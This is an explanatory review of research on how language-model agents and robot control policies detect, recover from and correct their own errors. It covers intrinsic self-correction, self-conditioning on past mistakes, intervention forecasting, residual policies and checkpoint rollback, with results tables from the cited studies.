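If a tool accepts a forbidden change without returning an error, the agent is in the situation described in the first row, unless it checks the result itself.

The first row describes intrinsic self-correction. It could still work, because checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it. For example, multiplying two numbers to confirm a factorisation is easier than factorising. But it is puzzling that a model would make a mistake it can already recognise.

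### Revision without outside information

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested intrinsic self-correction on models available in 2023, which had been trained by imitation and then with reinforcement learning. Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

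| Model | Test | First answer | After one revision | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Accuracy fell in every row, and other wordings of the review request didn't reverse the decline. Some of the drops were tiny. For example, GPT-4-Turbo's final loss of 1.5 points amounts to three questions out of 200.

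The models could not reliably judge whether their answers were right. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it did change an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards one of them.

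A good model has to be very selective about what it revises. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, b the share of right answers that revision spoils and c the share of wrong answers it repairs. Then

accuracy after revision = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c,

which is an improvement only if (1 − a)c > ab. With GPT-4's 95.5% on mathematics, a reviewer that repaired half of all wrong answers would still lower accuracy if it spoiled more than 2.4% of the right ones.

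Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, which Huang and colleagues traced to comparisons that favoured it. In some, the researchers used the known correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, so it never changed a right answer to a wrong one. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. It corrected 57% of its wrong answers, but two different random guesses among the four remaining options would have corrected half of them.

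Another paper had used a review prompt that explained the task better than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, first attempts scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. They also compared debate with majority voting on mathematics problems, using nine responses per problem for each method. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated over two rounds reached 83.0%, while a majority vote over independent responses reached 88.2%.

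### The conditions under which correction worked

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model improving its answers on general tasks by prompting itself for feedback. They identified the bottleneck as the feedback step, where the model has to notice and locate the error.

Correction did work when the model had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or had been fine-tuned on a large amount of correction data. It also worked on a few tasks that suited it unusually well, such as producing a list whose entries the model can check one at a time.

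Kamoi and colleagues also set a standard for testing such claims. The first attempt should be the best the system can produce with the information available to the corrector. If the corrector can use a search engine, for instance, the system should also use it for the first attempt. Otherwise the experiment may only show that searching helps. This doesn't apply to a program's test results, because they don't exist until the model has written the program.

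This standard is also useful for agents. An agent that corrects itself may do better because it repairs more mistakes, or because its training also taught it to make fewer. Only an experiment that switches the correction off can separate these two causes.

### How earlier errors cause later ones

A mistake that stays in a language-model agent's history can lead to more mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to integers between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

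They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3, two open-weight model families from 2025 trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having got every total right so far. If accuracy per turn stayed constant at p, that chance would fall to 50% after ln(0.5)/ln(p) turns, which is 69 turns for p = 0.99.

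Accuracy per turn also declined as the run went on. This measure counts an update as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so carrying an old error forward doesn't count as a new mistake. The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the errors already in it.

To separate the effect of length from that of past errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the proportion that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the proportion of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

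Larger models largely overcame the first effect but not the second. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce likely continuations. After a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

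Self-conditioning differs from the compounding error of a cloned robot, whose mistakes move it to unfamiliar places. In the running-sum experiment, a wrong total changes only the model's written record, since the dictionary and the next word stay the same, yet ε still rises. An agent that repairs an error but leaves the failed attempts in its history may therefore still be more likely to make mistakes afterwards, although the experiment didn't test that case.

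Similar patterns appear in real agent tasks but are harder to measure there. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' annotations of failed runs and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct in these tasks is subjective.

A model can also carry forward a wrong value that its own history contradicts. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, process a long list of records and number each one. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it, even though the preceding lines still showed the right sequence.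 When each later message began with the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

The text already contained the information needed to notice this error, but the model didn't use it. The reminder pointed out the error, located it and provided most of the correction. It was generated by a program that already had the answer, so using such reminders in practice means keeping the count in ordinary code.

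### Verification prompts, shorter histories and thinking

Sinha and colleagues tried three remedies for self-conditioning. The most obvious was to tell the model at every turn to check its previous total and recalculate it if necessary. For Gemma 3 models that wrote out their reasoning, this raised accuracy in the early turns. But the checks were so long that the models ran out of room sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled gained almost nothing. They often reasoned for too long and made arithmetic errors during the check.

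Extra text can also cause errors by itself. In Serval's counting task, inserting a block of irrelevant text before every step caused counting errors in all 20 runs, compared with none without the inserted text.

Removing old turns worked better. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns, Gemma 3 12B sustained the task for longer, and smaller windows helped more, because the model had fewer of its own errors to imitate. This suits a running sum, where the last total contains everything the next step needs, but an agent cancelling bookings also needs to know which ones it has already cancelled. A shorter history lowers ε for later steps but does not correct a total that is already wrong.

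The effect disappeared in Qwen3's thinking models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Such models write out long reasoning before each answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning to reach correct results. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the stability. Reinforcement learning may make a model aim at success instead of a likely continuation. The system also deletes the reasoning from previous turns, which may let the model approach each turn afresh, and the model's reasoning did not refer back to its earlier answers. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

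Reasoning models are the main change since the 2023 results. A reasoning model can try an approach, find a contradiction and start again before it commits to an answer, so much of the revision that used to be a separate step now happens within the first attempt. This fits Kamoi and colleagues' finding that large-scale fine-tuning can make correction work. The gains can be large. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers in a single turn, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,000.

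The older warning still applies to asking an agent to review its work afterwards. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a July 2026 survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, still concludes that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside grounding. The survey reviews existing research and does not run new tests on this year's models. Running sums also have a definite right answer at each turn, and thinking may protect an agent less when it has to judge from a web page whether its last click had the intended effect.

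### How often agents recover

Agents that use computers get feedback at every step, because each action produces a new screen. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined how often such agents recover from errors on their own. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 recorded runs with 1,403 errors, of which the agents resolved 725. Two language models drafted the labels, and three researchers checked every one.

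The desktop runs come from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in browsers, documents and spreadsheets. The web runs come from Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites. All four models were trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

| Model | Tasks | Runs | Errors per run | Errors recovered | Unrecovered errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Desktop | 304 | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
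| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Desktop | 339 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Desktop | 343 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Web | 273 | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Across the three desktop models, agents recovered from 54.8% of errors. The newer Claude model made about half as many errors per run as its predecessor and recovered from a larger share of them, which together cut unrecovered errors by two-thirds. Its recovery rate was also higher on the tasks where all three desktop models made errors, at 64.4% against 43.8%.

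The lower rate on web tasks is harder to interpret because the model, the agent software and the tasks all differed from the desktop runs. The web recordings also lacked screenshots, so the annotators had less evidence that a recovery had happened.

In one web run, the agent had to enter a departure city on an airline's site but typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead. It detected the problem one step later and reopened the airline's page three steps after that. Most recoveries were faster, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78.

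Where the annotators could identify when an agent recognized its error, it was usually about one step after the error, while the time from recognition to repair varied much more. These timings cover only errors that the agents eventually resolved, so they don't establish that fixing an error is harder than noticing it. Many of the unresolved errors may have lasted because the agent never noticed them.

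Agents sometimes repeated a type of error they had already recovered from, but they resolved 76.0% of these repeats, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. Selection could produce the same pattern, because error types that an agent has already resolved once are more likely to be easy ones.

### Recovery and finishing the task

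Duan and colleagues then compared error recovery with task completion in the 727 runs that contained at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Partial recovery was no better than no recovery, which makes sense if a single unresolved error is enough to make a run fail.

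These data are observational, so they can't show how much recovery raised completion. Easy tasks probably produce both more recoveries and more successes. Runs with partial recovery also contain at least two errors by definition, while runs with no recovery may contain just one, so the two groups differ in more than how well the agent recovered. An experiment to measure the effect of recovery would have to start agents from the same error and help only some of them. Even an agent that resolves every labelled error can run out of steps or miss a requirement, which may explain the 40% of runs that failed despite full recovery.

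### When to wait and when to intervene

If agents correct more than half of their desktop errors on their own, a system that intervenes after every error will often interrupt an agent that was about to recover. But waiting wastes time when the agent is stuck.

Waiting a few steps after an error helps predict whether the agent will recover. Of 100 desktop errors, agents eventually recover from about 55, and they recover from at least half of those within two steps. Of the errors that remain after two steps, agents will recover from at most about 27 and never recover from 45, so the chance of recovery has dropped from 55% to 38% or less.

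Duan and colleagues try to make the decision sooner, at the moment the error occurs. Their method, ReCoF, works as follows:

1. It takes the task, the erroneous step and up to four steps before it, including any screenshots.
2. Several small classifiers, trained on past errors and whether agents recovered from them, each estimate the chance that this one will persist.
3. A general-purpose language model reads the same steps and gives a yes-or-no verdict.
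4. A logistic regression combines these. The weight on each classifier depends on the verdict, so the same estimate can count for more or less when the language model expects a recovery.
5. If the combined probability exceeds a threshold set separately for each agent model, ReCoF recommends intervention.

On 238 errors from tasks it had not trained on, ReCoF identified 75% of the persistent errors by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64% by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 59% by Kimi K2.5, compared with 57%, 57% and 44% for the language model alone. The Kimi comparison is based on only 18 persistent errors, so the improvement amounts to two or three errors. Roughly 30% of ReCoF's recommendations to intervene were for errors that the agent later resolved. PrefixGuard and AgentForesight, the alarms from the previous section, did worse overall when Duan and colleagues adapted them to this question.

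ReCoF also needs a signal that an error has just occurred. In real use, a detector would have to supply this signal, and its false alarms and missed errors would add to ReCoF's own. Duan and colleagues did not test any interventions, so it is unknown whether following the forecasts would help agents finish more tasks.

The best threshold for intervening depends on the harm done by intervening needlessly and by waiting too long, which varies between jobs. If a needless intervention does harm C and waiting on a persistent error does harm L, intervening is worthwhile when the probability that the error will persist exceeds C/(C + L). If L is nine times C, that threshold is 10%. ReCoF's thresholds maximise a classification score that doesn't account for these harms. Waiting for the agent to recover makes little sense for an action such as a bank transfer, because the agent may be unable to undo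 the mistake even if it notices at once.

### Training on mistakes

Flawless demonstrations contain no recoveries for a cloned agent to copy. Training has to include mistakes, followed by something better than continuing with them.

Reinforcement learning is one way to train agents to correct their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2015 that trained language models on their own outputs, so that they would learn to respond to their errors instead of adding to them. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to self-correction with SCoRe, which rewards a model for improving on its own earlier attempt.

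Researchers have also synthesised recovery runs for computer-use agents. Duan and colleagues describe GUI-Reflection (2025), which trains agents to reflect on and correct errors in graphical interfaces, and RoTS (2026), which generates recovery runs for training. However, artificial mistakes may not resemble the ones the agent makes. For example, an agent that practises closing unwanted pop-up windows learns little about how to recover from selecting the wrong currency.

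### ReflectPO

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) builds its training runs from the agent's own mistakes. Li and Cai first measured how often Qwen3-8B, a 2025 reasoning model, recovered from mistakes without special training. A language-model judge found errors in 84% of Qwen3-8B's runs on two tool-use benchmarks, BFCL and τ²-bench. Qwen3-8B later corrected only 18.7% of the erroneous steps. This figure isn't comparable with ReInBench's 54.8%, partly because ReInBench counts a series of failed attempts at the same problem as one error, while Li and Cai count every erroneous step.

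Their method creates recovery runs in this way:

1. The agent attempts each task several times.
2. The system looks for a point where identical runs diverged and ended with different scores, or for a loop in which the agent repeated itself.
3. A stronger language model compares the better and worse branches, or examines the loop, and writes a hint about what to reconsider.
4. The system restores the environment to its state after the mistake, adds the hint and lets the agent continue.
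5. The change in the final score determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the agent's new actions.
6. Before updating the model, the system deletes the hint.

The hint helps the agent notice and locate its mistake during practice. The last step, the update, matters most because it teaches the model to take the same corrective actions without the hint. This method resembles DAgger, except that the hint writer doesn't have to know the right action.

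ReflectPO also uses the divergence points to judge ordinary actions. Suppose eight runs reach the same point and four of them succeed. If four of the eight chose action A and three of those succeeded, A gets a score of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. This is more precise than giving every action in a run credit for the run's final result.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's average score over the two benchmarks from 39.6% to 45.4%. Li and Cai's ablations show where the 5.7 points came from:

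| Training | Overall score | Added gain |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 39.6 | |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (Reinforce++) | 41.3 | 1.7 |
| With credit based on divergence points | 43.2 | 1.9 |
| With recovery runs as well (ReflectPO) | 45.4 | 2.1 |

Recovery runs account for a little over a third of the gain. Even that part may not come from better recovery, because practising the right action after a mistake can also teach the agent to choose it the first time. The agent made fewer errors than after ordinary reinforcement learning, but its rate of correcting erroneous steps was only 2.5 percentage points higher. ReflectPO adds no separate review at run time, so the gain can't come from one. Better first attempts probably explain most of the improvement, and better recovery explains a smaller part.

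Prompting models to correct themselves helped much less than ReflectPO. CRITIC, an earlier prompting method in which a model checks its output with tools, raised Qwen3-4B's score from 33.2% to 34.3%, a gain of 1.1 points compared with ReflectPO's 3.4. It lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 39.6% to 38.6%.

### Revising a driving action before it runs

*CorrectionPlanner* applies self-correction to driving. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a planner first to imitate human driving and then with reinforcement learning in a simulator. The planner picks each half-second movement from 1,024 options, much as a language model picks the next word from its vocabulary.

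A separate model, the collision critic, estimates whether the proposed movement will lead to a collision within the next few seconds. If it predicts one, the planner adds the movement to a list of rejected proposals and generates a new proposal with that list as an extra input. The loop ends when the critic accepts a proposal or the planner reaches the revision limit, usually five. This is self-correction with outside help, because the critic has learned from the consequences of simulated drives and gives the planner information that its first proposal did not use.

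During the imitation stage, Guo and colleagues trained the planner to produce the human driver's movement after a rejected one. This stage could cover immediate collisions but not those that a movement causes two seconds later, because recordings of human driving show only what happened after the human's own choices. To learn about later collisions, the planner had to drive in simulation, where other vehicles react to it. It earned a reward for progress and a penalty for any collision.

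The researchers then tested the finished planner with its correction loop switched off, which was necessary to separate the effect of the extra pass from that of better first attempts. The table shows simulated collision rates in percent on two driving datasets.

| Planner | Waymo data | nuPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.34 | 2.63 |
| Imitation only, with the correction loop | 2.31 | 2.58 |
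| Reinforcement learning without correction | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| CorrectionPlanner, loop switched off | 2.20 | 2.45 |
| CorrectionPlanner | 1.68 | 2.04 |

Here, most of the gain came from the correction loop. On the Waymo data, better first attempts lowered the collision rate by 0.14 points and the loop lowered it by another 0.52. On nuPlan, the reductions were 0.18 and 0.41. The planner trained by imitation alone gained almost nothing from the loop, so the loop needed reinforcement learning to be useful.

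The list of rejected movements also helped. When Guo and colleagues discarded rejected movements and sampled again from the same distribution without the list, the planner trained with reinforcement learning still had a collision rate of 2.09% on the Waymo data. Choosing the best of ten sampled trajectories gave a rate of 2.14%. New samples tended to resemble the movement the critic had just rejected, and best-of-N selection has the same limitation. The list moved the planner towards different movements.

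The critic's threshold determines how often the planner revises good movements:

| Threshold | Share of warnings that were right | Share of collisions predicted | Collision rate | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 21% | 93% | 1.47 | 77.5 |
| 0.75 | 68% | 74% | 1.68 | 94.2 |
| 0.80 | 87% | 31% | 2.00 | 94.7 |

These figures are for the Waymo data with up to five revisions, and progress is relative to the human driver's. The lowest threshold produced the fewest collisions, but the car made much less progress because about four in five warnings were false alarms. At the highest threshold, warnings came only about a second before a collision, which left little time to avoid it. When the planner revised every movement, whether or not the critic had flagged it, progress dropped sharply, much as indiscriminate revision had lowered the accuracy of language models in 2023.

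Raising the limit to eight or ten revisions brought no further improvement. Guo and colleagues attribute this partly to collisions that other drivers cause and partly to the planner getting stuck when every movement it proposes is unsafe.

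## Corrective policies and returning to an earlier state

CorrectionPlanner can get stuck because its critic only rejects movements, and the planner still has to propose a good one. Best-of-N selection has the same weakness. A corrective policy avoids it by changing the action directly. The most common kind is a residual policy, a small second model whose output the system adds to the base policy's:

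executed action = base action + correction.

When the correction is zero, the robot does exactly what the base policy would have done.

### Moving the peg over the hole

Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues (2024), in *From Imitation to Refinement*, tested this idea on six simulated assembly tasks. For each task they cloned a Diffusion Policy from 50 human demonstrations. In one task, where a robot arm has to push a peg into a hole with a clearance of 0.2 mm, the cloned policy succeeded 5% of the time.

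A common failure in their insertion tasks starts when the base policy pushes down before the part is over the hole. The part catches on the surface and shifts in the gripper. No demonstration shows a part held at that angle, so the base policy is out-of-distribution and the run fails.

With the residual policy, ResiP, an insertion goes like this:

1. The base policy plans a chunk of target positions for the hand, of which the robot will use the first eight, at ten a second.
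2. Before each of the eight, ResiP receives the current positions of the robot and the parts, along with the base policy's next target.
3. ResiP outputs a correction, and the robot moves to the corrected target.
4. After eight movements, the base policy plans again.

Suppose the peg is 1 mm to the left of the hole and the base policy's next target is 3 mm lower. A correction of 1 mm to the right and 3 mm up cancels the downward push and slides the peg over the hole. Once the peg is aligned, the correction can shrink to almost nothing, and the base policy's downward push completes the insertion.

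Ankile and colleagues trained ResiP by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when two parts fitted together and 0 otherwise. They also tried a form of best-of-N that sampled 20 chunks from the same base policy and chose among them with a learned estimate of future reward. The table gives success rates in percent over 1,024 runs.

| Task | Base policy | Best of 20 samples | With residual policy |
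|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole | 5 | 3 | 99 |
| One table leg | 54 | 57 | 98 |
| Round table | 12 | 18 | 94 |
| Lamp | 7 | 11 | 97 |
| Mug on rack | 26 | 31 | 88 |
| Two-armed insertion | 33 | 40 | 93 |

These figures are for each method's best saved version, so they slightly overstate performance, but that bias is far too small to explain the gap between the last two columns. The base policy's samples were too similar for selection to help much, while the residual policy could produce movements that the base policy almost never sampled.

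More demonstrations didn't close the gap either. On the table-leg task, cloning levelled off at about 80% even with 100,000 demonstrations generated by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. DAgger reached 90% with ResiP as the expert. Ankile and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difference to chunking, since a chunked policy can't react until the chunk ends. When they made the residual policy correct a whole chunk at once, its success rate fell from 98% to 92%. Random pushes to the parts also lowered its success rate more, by 19 percentage points compared with 12 for step-by-step correction.

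### Practice in simulation and a frozen base policy

ResiP needed about 75 million steps of practice to reach 85% on the table-leg task, and the researchers allowed up to 500 million. At ten steps a second, 75 million steps would take a single robot 87 days. Their simulator ran 1,024 copies of the task in parallel, at about 4,000 steps a second in total, so it could run 75 million steps in roughly five hours.

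Ankile and colleagues froze the base policy because applying reinforcement learning to it directly is difficult. Standard methods need the probability of each action, which a Diffusion Policy doesn't directly provide because it produces actions by removing noise over many rounds. Chunking adds to the difficulty because a policy that predicts eight movements at a time must learn to choose eight times as many numbers at once. Retraining can also erase skills the policy already has. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to a simpler chunked policy, training was unstable without an added penalty for drifting from the original, and success on the table-leg task reached only 70%.

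ResiP needs the exact position of every part, which a camera doesn't provide, so the researchers ran the residual policy only in simulation. They recorded its successful runs, rendered them as realistic images, and cloned a new policy for the real robot from these runs and 40 real demonstrations. The new policy completed the table-leg task in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 5 of 20 for a policy cloned from the real demonstrations alone.

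### Corrections from a person's hand

In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a residual policy on a real robot from human corrections instead of a reward. For each of two tasks, they first trained a Diffusion Policy to imitate 150 demonstrations. The tasks were flipping up books that lie flat on a shelf and fitting a thin belt around two pulleys.

A person then held a handle on the robot's arm while the base policy kept running. The arm yielded slightly to force, so the person could feel where the policy was moving it and nudge it. A button on the handle marked when each correction started and ended. The system recorded the difference between the policy's command and the corrected movement, along with the contact forces. Supervised learning then trained the residual policy to reproduce these differences, and to output no correction where the person had made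 none.

With 50 correction episodes per task, success rose from 40% to 100% on book flipping and from 20% to 70% on belt assembly, over 20 trials each. When the person took over the arm completely to make corrections, success was 45 percentage points lower on book flipping and 30 points lower on belt assembly. Residual policies trained on those corrections sometimes made large, jerky movements, which the researchers attribute to the abrupt handovers.

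The same corrections were much less useful for changing the base policy. Averaged over the ways of collecting corrections, retraining on the old and new data lowered success by 2 points on books and raised it by 5 on belts. Fine-tuning on the corrections alone lowered success by 30 points on books and 15 on belts.

But this comparison also favours the residual policy because that policy received readings from a force sensor that the base policy had never used, and it output target forces as well as movements. The best method without force reached only about 55% on books and 50% on belts. Three-quarters of the gain on books therefore depended on force, which helped the robot press the books against the shelf firmly enough for them to stand.

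Collecting corrections in several rounds, as DAgger does, also failed here, although training the residual policy once on all 50 episodes worked. When the researchers updated the policy after every few episodes, the person had to make larger and larger corrections, and the final policy failed every book trial.

### Whether to show the residual policy the base action

ResiP receives the base policy's planned movement as an input, which seems sensible, since the right correction depends on what it is correcting. Xu and colleagues tested this choice and got opposite results on their two tasks:

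| Task | With the base action as input | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Book flipping | 100% | 75% |
| Belt assembly | 25% | 70% |

The headline results use the better version for each task. An engineer who had to choose one version in advance would have got either 25% on belts and 100% on the other task, or 70% and 75%. The versions differ by nine trials out of 20 on belts and five out of 20 on the other task, so the difference on belts is less likely to be chance. The researchers do not explain why a different version did better on each task.

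In *SPARR*, Guo, Akinola and colleagues (2026) found that the input raised success on both tasks where they tested it, from 80% to 100% on one and from 80% to 95% on the other. Their residual policy learned from its own practice on the robot, so the two studies differ in training method as well as in tasks.

### Learning corrections by practice on the robot

SPARR's base policy learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, not by imitation, so SPARR's results are only indirect evidence about imitation-trained agents. The base policy failed on the real robot partly because it relied on an estimate of the socket's position that could be off by a millimetre. The residual policy receives camera images and force readings instead, so it can correct errors that the base policy can't detect.

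The robot first ran the base policy with some random variation until it had 20 successful runs. The residual policy then trained on these and on new attempts for half an hour, with no human help. At 15 actions a second, that is at most 27,000 steps, compared with the 75 million ResiP took to reach 85%. The task was also much easier than ResiP's, because each attempt began with the part in the gripper, 2 cm above the socket.

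On each of ten assembly tasks, SPARR succeeded in 95% to 100% of 20 trials, an average relative improvement of 38.4% over the base policy. Even a task with 20 successes out of 20 could have a true success rate as low as 83%. In another test, a base policy trained only on a round peg had to insert a rectangular one, which can be slightly rotated out of alignment. The residual policy learned to add the rotation needed to align the peg and succeeded in all 20 trials.

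A robot practicing without a person still needs a way to detect success automatically. SPARR's reward compares the hand's position with a known goal, which works for a plug in a socket but not for judging whether a towel is neatly folded. *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) describes practice on real robots as costly and potentially unsafe. It instead trains the residual policy in simulation and transfers it directly to the robot.

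### Why a small correction can't fix a wrong plan

If the base policy outputs target positions and no correction can exceed 1 cm, the commanded position always stays within 1 cm of the base policy's target. That is enough to fix a misaligned peg, but not to redirect a robot reaching for the wrong bottle, 20 cm from the right one. If the base policy instead outputs small movements from the current position, as SPARR's does, corrections can add up over many steps. But the base policy will keep steering back towards the wrong bottle, and the residual policy has to counteract this throughout.

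Allowing larger corrections doesn't remove the difficulty. A residual policy that can completely override the base policy has to learn the whole task, and it is no longer protected by staying close to behaviour that mostly works.

ResiP has no hard limit on its corrections, but it learned mainly small ones, and its results are consistent with that. When the parts started up to 5 cm from their usual positions instead of 1.5 cm, its success rate on the three furniture tasks fell to between 70% and 77%. Ankile and colleagues classified failures on the round table by watching a sample of 75 runs. Imprecise handling of the table leg caused 40% of the base policy's failures and none of ResiP's. A larger share of ResiP's remaining failures came from parts that the base policy couldn't reach. In one exception, ResiP learned to grasp the table's foot from the side when it couldn't reach the centre,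 a grasp that no demonstration had shown.

The base policy also has to succeed sometimes for the residual policy to learn. Xu and colleagues recommend a success rate of at least 10% to 20% before collecting corrections, and Guo and colleagues say their method can't fix a base policy that almost never succeeds. With plenty of practice, a lower success rate can be enough. ResiP raised success from 2% to 70% on the lamp task with widely scattered parts.

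A correction can also make a good action worse. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) adds bounded corrections to a frozen vision-language-action model and uses a critic to compare the base action with the corrected one. The robot executes the corrected action only if the critic gives it the higher value, so this protection depends on the critic's accuracy.

### Going back to a checkpoint

When the plan itself is wrong, the agent may have to undo what it has done. This is impossible for a robot that has dropped a glass, but a computer can restore a deleted file exactly. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a rollback system for language-model agents that work on files through a command line.

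The system saves a checkpoint each time the model is about to make a decision. Each checkpoint pairs the agent's context, meaning all the messages and tool results so far, with the state of the environment, meaning the files in its working directory. A rewind then works as follows:

1. The agent decides that its current path isn't working. After a failed submission, the system asks it to choose between repairing the work and going back.
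2. The system lists up to 80 earlier decisions, with a summary of what the agent did after each one and which files changed.
3. The agent picks one and writes a note about what it tried, what turned out to be false and what to try instead.
4. The system restores the files and the context to that point.
5. It adds the note to the restored context, together with the notes from any earlier rewinds, and the agent continues.

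AgentRewind lets the agent decide whether to take the first step, though an alarm could also trigger it. AgentRewind uses an existing model without further training, whereas *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) trains an agent by reinforcement learning to abandon unproductive paths and rewind.

One test task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. An agent running on GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then build a catalogue of image files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It repaired the library correctly but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images.

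An agent that carried on after the failure made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and it finished with nine of ten requirements met. Another agent started over after every failure, which restored the files but discarded the library repairs each time. None of its 26 restarts met every requirement. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment just before it ran the catalogue program. It recovered the six files, kept the repairs, and had a note warning about the setting. It then met all ten requirements.

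### Results on MettleBench

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks they adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements, in a fixed order that the agent can't see. When the agent submits its work, a program describes the first requirement the work fails. A run fails if five consecutive submissions fail the same requirement.

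The agents used GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI models from 2026 trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2 | 33.7 |
| Start over, with notes on past failures | 78.0 | 43.1 |
| Carry on, with a guard model reviewing each action | 34.1 | 36.2 |
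| AgentRewind | 87.8 | 51.2 |

AgentRewind's advantage over starting over was statistically significant for GPT-5.4 (p = 0.03) but not for GPT-5.4 mini (p = 0.10). The advantage was largest on the tasks that took the agents longest, where starting over discards the most work. The guard model, a small language model that blocked actions it classified as unsafe, nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate. False alarms are a likely cause, although the researchers didn't count them.

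They also took 50 failed runs and continued each one twice from the same state. Agents completed 8% of the runs when they could only continue forward and 30% when they could rewind.

MettleBench suits rollback unusually well because many of its tasks involve commands that destroy information, such as deleting a database column, although every task can be solved without going back. The gain was much smaller on the original version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks and one of the five benchmarks behind MettleBench. AgentRewind completed 83.1% of those tasks, compared with 78.7% when agents carried on without going back, a difference of four tasks. Both benchmarks also gave the agents reliable feedback about failed submissions. Without it, an agent might not detect that it should go back.

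### What to restore and what to keep

Zhuang and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time, using GPT-5.4 on MettleBench:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note carried over | 51.2% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |

Restoring the agent's context without restoring the files was worse than never rewinding. The context then described the files as they had been before the mistake, but the files still contained the damage.

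Rewinding without a note was also worse than carrying on. The researchers set the model to always choose its most likely output, so an agent returned to the same point with no new information would tend to repeat its mistake.

Leaving the failed attempt in the context lowered performance by 22 points. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that a model makes more errors when its history contains errors. But the old context also described changes that the rewind had undone, and this mismatch could explain some of the drop.

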